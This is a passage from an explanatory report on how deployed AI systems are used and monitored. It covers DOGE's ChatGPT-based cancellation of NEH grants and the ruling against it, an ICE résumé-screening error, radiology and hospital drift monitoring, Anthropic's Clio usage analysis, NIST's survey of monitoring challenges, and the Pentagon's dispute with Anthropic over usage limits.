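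Neither man could provide full human review, because McDonald knew the field but in practice had no authority to stop a cancellation, and Fox had that authority but had never worked in grant-making or the humanities. DOGE staff then sent the termination notices with McDonald's name typed at the bottom. One version cited the agency's priorities and the president's agenda but didn't mention DEI or ChatGPT, so a recipient could not have known there was a one-sentence reason to dispute.

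DOGE listed about 1,477 grants for cancellation, and only about 40 Biden-era grants survived. The government cancelled 1,057 grants because it had classed them as DEI. The other 420 or so had no DEI label, and McMahon found that the government cancelled them because the previous administration had awarded them. A more careful prompt might therefore have saved few grants. DOGE may often have used ChatGPT's answers to justify cancellations it would have made anyway.

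### The government's defence and the ruling

The government argued that it was lawfully carrying out the president's orders, rewarding merit and cutting waste. McMahon accepted that such aims could be legitimate but found no evidence that anyone had compared the merits of the grants. McDonald testified that he had made the final decisions, but McMahon rejected this in light of his own email.

The government also suggested that ChatGPT was responsible for any discrimination between viewpoints. McMahon replied that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had picked the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. If the government's argument were accepted, an agency could avoid responsibility for a decision by asking a chatbot to make it.

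McMahon ruled that the cancellations violated constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. She ordered the government to withdraw the notices but did not order it to pay the grants immediately. A federal appeals court is considering the equal protection question, according to the Constitutional Accountability Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*.

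More accurate labels would not have made the cancellations lawful. Congress had told the NEH to support work on the culture of minority and tribal communities, so a project correctly labeled "yes" could be one the agency was supposed to fund.

The use of ChatGPT became public only because of the lawsuit. The government first gave the court 27 documents, none mentioning AI, as the complete record of its decision. After the court ordered a fuller search, the government produced about 3,700 more. According to ACLS (2026), the scholarly federation that led one of the two suits, the plaintiffs described the ChatGPT process in a court filing on 6 March 2026, 11 months after the cancellations. Fox and Cavanaugh had also used the messaging app Signal with automatic deletion. McMahon criticised the government's record-keeping but imposed no penalty, partly because the plaintiffs had won without the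 missing messages.

### The immigration recruits

The evidence about Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) is thinner, because it comes mainly from two officials who spoke anonymously to NBC News for a report published in January 2026. ICE was trying to hire 10,000 officers. The Independent's *AI error pushed new ICE agents into the field without proper training* explains that ICE used an AI tool to find applicants who were already law enforcement officers, and that these recruits took a four-week online course. Other recruits had to spend eight weeks at an academy in Georgia, where they studied immigration law, handled firearms and took fitness tests.

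The tool selected anyone with the word "officer" in their résumé, including compliance officers and people who only hoped to become agents, according to Raw Story. Some of them went to field offices after the shorter course. News reports called the tool AI, but they describe a keyword search. A language model given a clear question would probably have distinguished a compliance officer from a police officer, so this may be poor automation that didn't involve a language model.

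ICE would have found the problem if it had tested the tool on as few as 20 résumés, including those of a compliance officer and a security guard, and compared the results with a recruiter's decisions. The Daily Beast reports that the tool classed most new applicants as law enforcement officers, so someone who knew roughly how many experienced officers were applying could also have spotted the error from the totals alone.

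The two officials said that field offices give officers further instruction before deploying them, and that the affected recruits had probably received it. Particle.news' *ICE AI Hiring Error Sent Undertrained Recruits Into the Field, Report Says*, a summary of other outlets' reporting, adds that ICE discovered the mistake in mid-autumn 2025, began checking new hires by hand and ordered the affected recruits back to the academy. But the officials did not know how many recruits had missed the proper training or whether any had made arrests. Without a list of those recruits, ICE could not be sure that all of them had received the extra instruction.

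ICE could have handled doubtful cases more safely by sending everyone to the academy unless a recruiter had confirmed their previous police job. An experienced officer sent there by mistake loses some weeks, but sending an untrained recruit to a field office can put an armed and unprepared person in charge of an arrest.

### How one employee can build a decision system

Before an agency uses a conventional risk score, a supplier usually writes a manual, a purchasing officer signs a contract, and researchers may test the score on local cases. These steps often fail, as they did when hospitals adopted Epic's sepsis model without evidence that it worked on their patients. But they produce documents, and the people involved can answer questions about them.

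An employee with access to a general-purpose model can skip all of this, because the model needs no new training data or specialised software. The employee exports a spreadsheet, writes an instruction that sets the category and the threshold, collects the answers, sorts the rows and decides what happens to the cases marked "yes". Colleagues who receive the spreadsheet may assume that a person wrote the comments in it. The officials responsible for applying rules on high-impact AI cannot apply them to a system they don't know exists.

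OpenAI's tests could not have validated Fox's system. ChatGPT may be good at summarising a grant description, but OpenAI could not check it against a definition of DEI that Fox never wrote. By writing the question, Fox in effect became both the developer and the deployer of a new classifier, and nobody else was responsible for testing it.

Such tools can still help an official decide which of a thousand contracts to review first, and a model might find likely duplicates faster than a person could. A mistake does little harm if someone who knows the service reads the contract before cancelling it, and if the official also samples the contracts that the model did not flag.

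Checking the labels need not take long either. Suppose a model flags 700 of 1,000 grants. Two staff members independently read a random 50 of the flagged grants, without seeing the model's reasons, and agree that 30 belong in the category. That suggests about 60% of the flags are right and about 280 are wrong. Because the sample is small, the true number of wrong flags could plausibly be between 190 and 370, but even 190 would be a good reason not to send 700 termination letters. If the two readers often disagree, the category needs a clearer definition before anyone asks a model to apply it.

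It would be even easier for the employee to keep a record of the prompt, the model's name and version, the text it received, its answers and who made each decision. Lavingia published his full prompt on the code-sharing site GitHub, so outsiders could read and criticise it line by line. Eric Loomis could not examine the formula behind his COMPAS score in this way because it was secret.

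## How hospitals monitor a model after installation

Since October 2024, British healthcare providers have had to keep a register of all software that helps to interpret images made with ionising radiation, such as X-rays and CT scans. The register lists each product's name and maker, the year the hospital installed it, the current version, and the year the hospital installed that version.

In its March 2026 guidance, the Royal College of Radiologists makes this inventory the first step of monitoring and recommends adding AI devices that don't involve radiation to it. The department then decides what to measure, collects the data and acts on problems. The College also wants each department to name one person responsible for this work.

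### What to measure and when to act

The College divides monitoring into people (whether all users use the tool as intended), process (whether the tool handles every relevant scan and returns results promptly) and product (whether it detects findings accurately). A department that measured only accuracy could easily overlook a failure like the one in the College's example, where the triage software never examined a child's scan.

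Even when hospitals monitor accuracy, the choice of measure matters. *AI Monitoring*, a post from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, describes a model that predicted which heart failure patients would return to hospital. The model passed the usual test of how well it ranked patients by risk. But when an oversight committee asked how often its high-risk flags were right, it learned that fewer than half were. Staff who receive flags this unreliable every week soon learn to ignore them.

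The College recommends regularly auditing the software against laboratory results or the patient's final outcome where possible, and otherwise against the radiologist's report or later scans. Departments should also track how often the software and the radiologists disagree, compare results between scanners, and count the follow-up scans and referrals that the software leads to.

If performance changes, the department should ask the vendor why and warn other hospitals that use the product. It should report any event that harmed or nearly harmed a patient to the Yellow Card scheme, run by Britain's device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA).

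### The pneumothorax audit

The College illustrates these steps with software for detecting pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall) on chest X-rays. The audit begins with a silent trial.

In the simple version, staff re-examine every X-ray the software flagged and work out what share of the flags were right. This takes little time but cannot find cases the software missed. In the fuller version, a program searches all the radiology reports for mentions of pneumothorax, leaving out phrases such as "no pneumothorax", and matches them with the software's results. Expert radiologists settle the disagreements. The department can then calculate sensitivity, specificity, positive predictive value and negative predictive value (the share of unflagged patients who don't have the condition). It also calculates an enhanced detection rate (EDR):

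EDR = confirmed cases the software found but the report missed / all confirmed cases

Suppose radiologists identified 95 cases in their original reports. The software found 80 of these and five more that they had missed, which makes 100 confirmed cases and an EDR of 5%. The software's sensitivity is 85%, lower than the radiologists' 95%, but it would still have helped five patients. An audit that treated the original reports as correct would count those five as false alarms, so auditors have to replace the reports with the experts' verdicts before calculating the other measures. As in the study of Aidoc's haemorrhage tool, the count still leaves out any case that both the software and the radiologists missed.

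In the live phase, clinicians see the results and the department repeats the audit. It also checks whether emergency doctors recorded the pneumothorax in their notes before the radiology report arrived. This is a good measure of benefit, because the emergency doctor often has to treat the patient before that report arrives. A change between the phases could also have causes other than the model, such as new staff.

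The College suggests that if disagreement between software and radiologists rises from 3% to 8% over two consecutive audits, a department could review the affected cases and monitor all pneumothorax detections more closely until it finds the cause. These figures are only an illustration, and the College leaves each department to set its own limits. A rise of this size could easily be due to chance if each audit covers 100 cases, but almost certainly not if each covers 500.

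Automation bias can also reduce disagreement between radiologists and the software. Once radiologists see the software's answer, they may agree with it more often even if the software has got worse. A department could test for this by having radiologists read a random sample of X-rays before they see the software's answer.

### Changes to scanners and software

A model's results can change a great deal without any change to the model. When a British breast-screening service upgraded the software on its mammography machines, the share of women an AI tool would have recalled for further tests roughly tripled. The upgrade changed the contrast and processing of the images. The service upgraded the machines on different dates, and each machine's recall rate jumped when it was upgraded, which helped researchers identify the cause. Human readers were about as accurate as before.

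The College's account of this case is misleading. The researchers were testing the tool on past mammograms, so the error did not lead to any unnecessary recalls, but the College describes the tool as already in use. The account also links a recall rate of nearly 50% to the upgrade, but that figure came from applying the maker's preset threshold to the whole dataset. With a threshold set for the site, the monthly rate was 8–13% before the upgrade and 24–39% after it.

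Using separate thresholds for the two software versions lowered the AI's overall recall rate to 13%. The first human reader recalled 5.4% of women, so the AI still raised far more false alarms. However, it would have found 277 of the 303 cancers, while the reader found 261.

A silent trial can reveal such a problem before the tool affects patients. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a test of Google's mammography AI on 115,973 past mammograms from five British screening services. The AI found more cancers than the first human reader. When the researchers then ran it at 12 sites without letting it influence care, the data differed enough that they had to reset the threshold.

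Setting a threshold for each machine requires known cancers, which are rare. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) compared general and device-specific thresholds on 22,673 Swiss mammograms from three devices. The data included only 130 cancers, an average of about 43 per device.

Updates to the AI itself need checking too. The College describes a hospital that ran scans through both the old and new versions of a tool that measures lung nodules after it was updated. The two versions gave different nodule counts in 80% of cases, and in about 20% of patients the measured sizes differed enough to change the follow-up. This kind of comparison is quick because nobody needs to know a nodule's true size, but for the same reason it cannot show which version is right.

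### Comparing new data with old

Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, routinely checks for drift in Control Tower, a model that predicts which inpatients need palliative care (relief from the symptoms and distress of serious illness). *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice*, by Faust, Wilson and colleagues, describes a platform that compares the model's 126 inputs and its risk scores from the last two weeks with the training data.

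For numerical inputs such as age, the platform uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

D = max |F_recent(x) − F_training(x)|

F(x) is the share of patients with a value of x or less. If 40% of the training patients but 55% of recent patients were aged 60 or under, and the gap was smaller at every other age, D would be 0.15. For yes-or-no inputs, a chi-square test compares the counts instead.

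These tests can flag differences too small to matter, because Control Tower runs about 80,000 times a day and with that much data even a trivial difference can be statistically significant. At a 5% significance level, they would also flag about six of the 126 inputs on average even if nothing had changed. The platform therefore also ranks inputs by their influence on the model, so that staff can investigate the most important ones first.

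One of these checks revealed a gradual fall in the number of troponin tests, which detect damage to the heart muscle. Doctors were still ordering the tests, but the hospital had adopted a new laboratory code that the model did not recognise. The team fixed the problem by linking the new code to the old input. If the team had instead retrained the model automatically, it might have learned to treat the missing results as meaningful.

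A control chart is a simpler way to follow a single figure over time, such as the share of scans the software flags. Staff plot the figure every week and investigate when it crosses a limit, often set at three standard deviations from the usual rate p̄:

limits = p̄ ± 3 × √(p̄ × (1 − p̄) / n)

If software usually flags 10% of scans and a department performs 400 a week, the limits are 5.5% and 14.5%. A rate of 30% would be obvious in the first week. A rise to 12% would usually stay within the limits, so staff also need to compare longer periods.

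### Detecting a new population or a new use

Other checks compare predictions with what happened to patients. A model is calibrated if its predicted risks match the actual rates. If it gives 500 patients a 20% risk of an event, about 100 of them should have it. If 150 do, the model understates the risk for this group.

Subgroup results can reveal errors that an average hides. Suppose a hospital has 200 confirmed haemorrhages, 180 in adults and 20 in children. If the software finds 171 in adults and 10 in children, its overall sensitivity is 90.5%, but it misses half of the haemorrhages in children. The estimate for children is rough because it is based on only 20 cases.

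| Check | Can it detect a new population? | Can it detect a new use? | Does it need ground truth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input distributions | Yes, if the recorded inputs differ | Rarely | No |
| Control chart of scores or flags | Often, but not the cause | Rarely | No |
| Calibration | Yes, if predictions become less accurate | Rarely | Yes |
| Accuracy by subgroup | Yes, for groups the hospital records | Rarely | Yes |
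| Staff interviews and records of decisions | Sometimes | Yes | No |

Most statistical checks don't detect when staff start using a model for a new purpose, because the new use may not change the data, at least at first. To detect it, the hospital has to ask staff how they use the scores or compare the scores with what staff did next. IHI recommends tracking whether clinicians act on a tool's output and whether they have developed workarounds.

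Even when a check detects a change, the cause may be unclear. In *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models*, Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues (2026) present the views of an expert group hosted by the MHRA. They suggest checking first whether the model has become less accurate, then whether the patients or measurements have changed, and finally whether the definition of the outcome has changed.

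That order requires ground truth from the start, which many hospitals don't have. Mayo's team planned to record which patients received palliative care, but this needed a separate data system and other work took priority, so they monitored the risk scores instead. Over two years the average score rose by 0.005% a day, which the team considered small. If the figure is in percentage points, the total rise would be about 3.7 points, a noticeable change for a model whose scores are mostly close to zero.

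A model can also remain accurate but become harder to use when the patient population changes. If a hospital starts to admit older patients, more patients may score above the threshold at which staff must act. Rotalinti and colleagues point out that the number of people treated can then change even though the model still ranks patients correctly.

### When treatment hides whether an alert was right

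The recorded outcomes used to check a model can be misleading once staff act on its output. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients will develop sepsis unless they are treated early. A model alerts staff to 100 patients, including 40 of those 50, and treatment prevents sepsis in 30 of the 40.

| | If nobody acts on the alerts | If staff treat alerted patients |
|---|---|---|
| Alerted patients who develop sepsis | 40 | 10 |
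| Other patients who develop sepsis | 10 | 10 |
| Share of alerts that look right | 40% | 10% |
| Share of sepsis cases with an alert | 80% | 50% |

The model makes the same predictions in both columns, but it looks much worse in the second because its predictions helped save patients. If the hospital then retrained the model on these records, the model could learn that these patients were at low risk.

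Rotalinti and colleagues describe how sepsis alerts can simultaneously change patients' condition, doctors' orders and the relation between inputs and outcomes. They consider it an unsolved problem to work out how much each change contributes to a fall in performance.

Acting on a score can also make it look more accurate than it is, as with nH Predict. In Control Tower, a patient counts as having needed palliative care if they had a palliative care consultation, but the palliative care team sees the scores, so a high score may prompt the consultation. Even if Mayo's team had collected the outcomes they planned to, those outcomes would not have been an independent test of the scores.

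A silent trial avoids both problems because nobody acts on the output. After the silent trial, a hospital could show alerts for a random selection of patients or wards and compare the outcomes, though withholding alerts from the rest becomes hard to justify once there is good evidence that they help. Mayo ran a clinical trial of Control Tower from 2019 to 2022. Software that detects a condition already visible on a scan is easier to check. Treating a pneumothorax does not remove it from the earlier X-ray, so experts can still check whether the flag was right.

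### Legal duties in Britain and the United States

In Great Britain, manufacturers' duties to monitor their devices come from *The Medical Devices (Post-market Surveillance Requirements) (Amendment) (Great Britain) Regulations 2024*. According to the MHRA, these rules became law on 16 December 2024 and took effect on 16 June 2025. BSI, a standards body, confirms the June date in *Great Britain's Updated Post-Market Surveillance Requirements Now in Force*. The rules apply to devices that manufacturers put on the market or into service from that date. The College instead dates them to 1 October 2024, when the duty to keep a software register began.

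The manufacturer must have a surveillance plan that sets thresholds for reassessing the device's risks and specifies a statistical method for detecting a significant rise in incidents. The manufacturer must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, within 10 days if someone died or their health worsened seriously and unexpectedly, and within 2 days if there is a serious threat to public health.

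The regulations define an incident partly as a malfunction during use "in accordance with the instructions for use". A failure during off-label use would not meet that part. It might still count as an incident under other parts, which cover inadequate information from the maker and wrong diagnostic results that inform treatment.

Makers of all but the lowest-risk devices must also produce a safety report every year or two. It must describe the population using the device and, where practicable, estimate how often people use it. If that description covers patients, it could reveal that hospitals have started using an adult tool on children. But the report does not have to list the decisions hospitals make with the device's output, so a new use could go unrecorded.

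Hospitals have duties separate from the developer's. The NHS guidance *Monitoring the safety and effectiveness of digital technologies*, last reviewed in January 2023, tells them to help the developer with surveillance, assess the effect of updates and report safety concerns. The clinical safety standard DCB0160 makes such monitoring a legal requirement in England and Wales. The NHS guidance also warns hospitals not to assume that the developer will be fully liable if a patient is harmed.

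The US FDA emphasises planning for changes to a model. Rotalinti and colleagues describe its predetermined change control plans, in which a maker sets out the changes it expects to make, how it will test them, and how it will reverse an update that worsens performance. In their ten guiding principles, published in 2021, the FDA, the MHRA and Health Canada also stress monitoring the performance of models in use.

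A change control plan covers changes to the AI, so it would not have prevented the jump in mammography recalls unless the AI's maker had anticipated an upgrade to another company's machine. Regulators don't usually monitor devices continuously, so they depend on manufacturers to notice such problems, and manufacturers depend on hospitals for much of the data.

### How many hospitals monitor, and what it costs

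In a national survey, 79% of American hospitals that use predictive AI reported evaluating or monitoring at least some of their models after installation, but only 58% reported doing so for all or most of them (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025, *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*). *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* gives only the lower figure, 58.1%, so readers can find two quite different rates for the same year.

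Both figures may be too high. About half of the hospitals responded to the survey, and those that did were reporting on their own practice. The question combined evaluation with monitoring, so a single test after installation might count. Another 18% of hospitals didn't know whether they monitored their models. Most hospitals (74%) named more than one group or person as accountable for evaluation. Several reviewers may notice more problems, but each may assume that another is checking. That risk is a good reason for the College's rule that one person should be responsible.

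The best evidence on how much staff time monitoring takes comes from Mayo. Its team spent six months developing and introducing the monitoring platform, then checked it every Monday and Thursday. Four people took monthly turns, and a check took 5 to 10 minutes if nothing was wrong. That is about 9 to 17 hours a year for one model, or 260 to 520 hours for a hospital with 30 similar models, excluding time spent fixing faults. Faust and colleagues published a sample of 14 errors. Only the troponin problem was drift in a clinical input, and most of the others were technical failures, such as an expired server certificate.

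Mayo already had data scientists and a system for storing the necessary patient data. Many hospitals have neither, and IHI reports that most health systems lack the staff or funding for comprehensive monitoring and rely on manual audits and periodic reviews. In the survey by Chang and colleagues, small, rural and independent hospitals were less likely to test their models locally for accuracy and bias. A regional service that monitored the same product for many hospitals could spread the cost among them, and having more cases would make rare errors easier to detect.

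Generative AI tools are the newest and the hardest to check. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, up from 32% a year earlier. Its most common use was to write notes from recordings of appointments. A note has no single score to plot on a control chart, and an otherwise accurate note can omit an allergy. IHI suggests that clinicians review such notes in a structured way but considers the methods immature. The College's guidance does not cover these tools.

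Hospitals that cannot afford regular audits may rely on staff to report errors. The College says that user feedback can give early warning of problems that audits miss, but it cites no evidence on how reliable this feedback is. As with the sepsis alerts, staff are probably better at noticing false alarms than missed cases, and they may stop reporting false alarms once they get used to them.

A hospital could measure what share of a model's errors staff report by comparing their reports with an audit of randomly chosen cases from the same period. If the audit found 40 errors and staff had reported six of them, the reporting rate would be 15%. At that rate, a month without complaints would not show that the model was working well.

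## How developers find out what general-purpose models are used for

A hospital can ask its nurses how they use a risk score, but the developer of a general-purpose chatbot can't interview all of its millions of users, who bring it tasks as different as tax returns and wedding speeches. The developer has records of many of their conversations, but reading these would invade people's privacy, and there are too many for any team to read. Some developers therefore use language models to summarise the conversations.

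### How Clio works

Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, has documented its method in unusual detail. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that shows analysts what people use Claude for without showing them any conversations. Anthropic has since renamed it Anthropic Insights. It works in six steps:

1. An analyst writes a question, such as what task the user wanted done. A language model answers it for every conversation in a sample, with instructions to leave out private details.
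2. Another model converts each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm then sorts the embeddings into clusters.
3. The system discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. A model reads a sample from each remaining cluster and writes a title and short summary, again without private details.
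5. A model checks the summaries and removes any cluster that still contains private information.
6. The system arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, from a few dozen broad topics down to thousands of narrow ones, which the analyst can browse.

The sorting algorithm in the second step is k-means. It looks for the clusters that make this total as small as possible:

total = Σ (distance from each embedding to the centre of its cluster)²

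Suppose a woman asks Claude to help her appeal against the refusal of a disability benefit, and mentions her diagnosis and her street. The first step might reduce her request to "get help appealing a benefit decision". The analyst would see a cluster on benefit appeals and its share of the sample if hundreds of people asked for similar help, but would see nothing about these requests if only three people did.

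Clio's main advantage is that nobody has to guess the uses in advance. In a million conversations from Claude's free and Pro plans, the largest category was web and mobile app development, at just over 10%. Anthropic also found people using Claude to interpret their dreams and run fantasy role-playing games. In October 2024, Anthropic released a model that could operate a computer desktop. It ran Clio on the model's conversations because it knew it could not have anticipated every risk in testing.

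### Tests of accuracy and privacy

To check Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they already knew. Clio put 94% of them in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Real conversations are probably harder to sort, because they can change topic partway through. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so computing costs are not a good reason to avoid measuring use.

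In a privacy test of Clio on 5,000 real conversations, the final clusters contained no private information. The test used a strict definition of "private", which included details that could identify a village of 100 people or a business of 15, but a test of this size could easily miss a rare leak. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) argues that Clio's layers of protection are rules of thumb, and shows that they can fail, using a local copy of Clio and artificial medical chats.

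The alternative is a formal guarantee such as differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can affect the published result. If D and D′ are two datasets that differ only in one person's conversations, then for every set of possible results S:

P(result from D is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(result from D′ is in S)

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. At ε = 0.1, including someone's conversations can raise the probability of any result by at most about 11%. Tamkin and colleagues considered such guarantees difficult to apply to written summaries, but Annamalai and colleagues point to another system, Urania, that offers formal guarantees.

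Anthropic has since had outsiders test the privacy of the data it publishes. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from one set of clusters and failed. They did link one cluster to a popular open-source project, and Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially. The higher minimum will protect users better but also hide more uncommon uses.

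### What Clio misses

Uncommon uses can still involve many people. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 concerns a particular use, and Clio discards clusters with fewer than 50 conversations. A sample of 250,000 conversations would contain about 25 concerning that use, so Clio would discard them. If the developer handled 100 million conversations in the same period, about 10,000 would have involved that use.

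The minimum number of accounts also excludes repeated use by one person. Justin Fox asked ChatGPT the same question about diversity programmes for one government grant after another. If he had used Claude, his requests might have formed a cluster, but the system would have discarded it because they all came from him.

The published research also leaves out business customers, including those who use Claude through an application programming interface (API), which lets one company's software send requests to another's. These customers are probably the most likely to build a model into decisions about other people. Anthropic runs Clio on some API traffic for safety investigations, but only authorised staff can see the results, and it excludes certain organisations whose contracts forbid Anthropic from keeping their data.

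Badly worded questions also cause errors. If an analyst asks about each user's attitude to running, the model will report one even when the conversation gives no evidence of it. In Anthropic's example, it might infer that someone who wants book recommendations prefers sitting still. Similarly, a question about what went wrong in each conversation will produce a problem every time unless "nothing" is an allowed answer. Analysts may not notice these errors because they can't read the conversations.

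### Classifiers and usage reports

OpenAI's researchers sorted ChatGPT messages into 24 fixed categories. Fixed categories make it easy to compare one month with the next, but an unexpected use gets counted under the closest category and doesn't show up separately.

Developers also use safety classifiers to flag individual conversations that are likely to break the rules. Tamkin and colleagues compared Anthropic's classifiers with a model that rated how worrying each conversation was. Across clusters, the two measures had a correlation of 0.71, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The classifiers wrongly flagged people who wanted help with their CVs and often missed translations of sexually explicit text. Some of these apparent errors may be the model's own, because the comparison treats its ratings as correct.

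Some abuse is visible only across many conversations. For safety work, Anthropic turns off the minimum cluster sizes and can trace results to accounts. It found a large group of accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but staff investigated, concluded that the accounts were working together, and removed them.

| Method | What it can find | What it tends to miss |
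|---|---|---|
| Fixed categories | Trends in known uses | Uses without a category |
| Clusters | Common uses that nobody expected | Rare uses and single customers |
| Safety classifiers | Conversations that may break a rule | Permitted uses that suit the model badly |
| Reports from deployers | The decision that follows an answer | Anything the deployer doesn't record or disclose |

Outsiders mostly depend on what developers choose to publish. Annamalai and colleagues note that several other companies have tools similar to Clio but don't document them well enough for anyone else to test them.

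*Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a 2026 pilot in which outside teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations. The teams received only clusters and totals. Anthropic could remove private or confidential information and details that would help people break its rules, but it had no say over the conclusions.

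The Stanford team found that more than half of the conversations involved consequential tasks, meaning work that affects other people or is hard to undo. In nearly three-quarters, the user directed the work and Claude assisted. The first result is unusually relevant to intended use because it covers the stakes of a task as well as its topic. But it relies on Claude's estimate of those stakes, and nobody checked what users did with the answers.

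### Why a request does not reveal the decision

Suppose three companies give a model the same instruction to score a CV from one to ten. One company uses the score to decide which CVs a recruiter reads first. Another automatically rejects everyone who scores below seven. The third is testing the software and throws the scores away. The developer receives the same request from all three. In Suresh and Guttag's notation, the developer has the data x and the prediction f(x), but not the other information z, the process h or the decision d.

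The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone can download them and run the model on their own computers without the developer receiving their requests. Download counts show interest in a model but not how people use it. The Singapore Consensus, an international statement of research priorities (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. It warns that people can alter these models and use them maliciously without oversight, and it calls for tools to trace where harmful models came from.

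Organisations can have good reasons to want a model that its developer can't monitor. A hospital that runs a model on its own servers, for example, doesn't have to send patient records to another company. But only the hospital can then monitor the model, which is a problem if it has nobody to do so.

Developers don't have all the evidence about how their models are used. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) compares who can examine a deployed system. The developer's own teams have full access to the model, regulators and trusted auditors usually have some, and independent researchers and users can only try inputs and see the outputs. But users may notice failures that never occurred in testing. For instance, a rejected job applicant knows the outcome but may not know that a model was involved.

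### NIST AI 800-4

In March 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a survey of these problems, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). The survey draws on a review of 87 papers and three workshops held in 2025, which were attended by about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. It divides monitoring into six categories. The examples here come from cases described earlier.

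| Category | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Checking sepsis alerts against patients' outcomes |
| Operational | Whether the service runs reliably | Finding an expired server certificate |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact | Checking whether radiologists accept wrong flags |
| Security | Attacks and misuse | Detecting accounts that work together to break the rules |
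| Compliance | Laws, standards and policies | Checking that a clinician reassesses a patient before an insurer ends cover |
| Large-scale impacts | Wider effects on people | Following the mental health of chatbot users |

The most basic obstacle is the lack of trusted standards for what to measure and how. One participant said that it was "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how". The right measure also depends on the use, so a company can't easily build one monitoring tool for all its customers. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports a related weakness, that most organisations don't systematically list the ways their systems could be misused. Without such a list, they can hardly decide what to look for.

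A developer often learns how a customer uses its model only if the customer monitors that use and shares the results. Employers also have trouble tracking how their own staff use chatbots, since staff may ask work questions through personal accounts. Public databases of AI incidents have differing criteria, and one participant complained that they depend heavily on news coverage. An error that no journalist reports, such as a wrongly refused benefit, may never enter them.

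Participants also raised the cost of computing, the shortage of qualified staff and the risk that monitoring would expose private data. Companies under competitive pressure may prefer to spend money on a new product rather than on monitoring. When a company pays to investigate a failure, its competitors can learn from the result for free.

Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, while security was more prominent in the literature. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected human factors. The comparison is rough because they counted individual comments from the workshops but whole papers from the literature, so a paper with twenty passages on automation bias counts once. The papers were also not a random sample, since the team found many through citations and participants' suggestions.

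The suggestion is still plausible. A researcher can test a model for security flaws from a desk, but studying how staff respond to a score requires access to a workplace and months of observation. In several earlier cases, the serious mistakes happened when staff responded to the model's output, for example when they took the absence of a flag on a child's scan as a good sign.

### Proposals for sharing data

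Stein and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers, deployers and governments combine three kinds of data: integration data (which products and organisations use a model), usage data and incident data. Together they can find patterns that none of them could find alone. In an invented example, a developer knows that 40 housing offices use its model. The offices know that 12 of them let it refuse applications automatically. An ombudsman has received 300 complaints, 250 of them about those 12 offices. Those 12 are 30% of the offices but account for 83% of the complaints. Unless they also handle far more applications than the others, automatic refusal is the obvious thing to investigate.

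Later proposals extend the idea. The Singapore Consensus proposes that companies share safety information, even with competitors, and use shared channels to report serious cyber incidents involving AI. Other proposals would assign identifiers to AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, so that investigators can trace what the agents did.

The privacy objection is strongest against sharing raw records. Rao and colleagues cite work noting that activity logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent, and that promises to business customers may also prevent sharing. Even an agent's anonymous identifier could expose its user if someone combined it with the times and details of the agent's actions.

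Companies also have commercial reasons to refuse to share usage data. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that competitors could learn about a developer's customers from it. A deployer may not want to reveal which supplier it uses or how many cases it handles.

Much of the useful information is less sensitive than a conversation. Without sharing names or transcripts, a deployer could report what decision the model informs, whom it affects, whether a person reviews each case, how many cases it handles and how often reviewers overrule it. A regulator could keep each company's answers confidential and publish only totals, which would meet most of the commercial objection. It would also have to check some answers, because a deployer may report that a person reviews every case when that person only signs a list. Most management of AI risks is currently voluntary, according to the *International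 AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), though a few jurisdictions have begun to require some practices.

### The Pentagon's rejection of Anthropic's limits

A developer can also try to control use through its contracts, without observing what customers do with its model. Anthropic loosened its terms for US national security customers but kept its bans on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes what followed, based on the appeals court's opinion.

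In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared that Claude presented a significant supply chain risk in the department's systems. Three days later the department ordered Claude's removal within 180 days.

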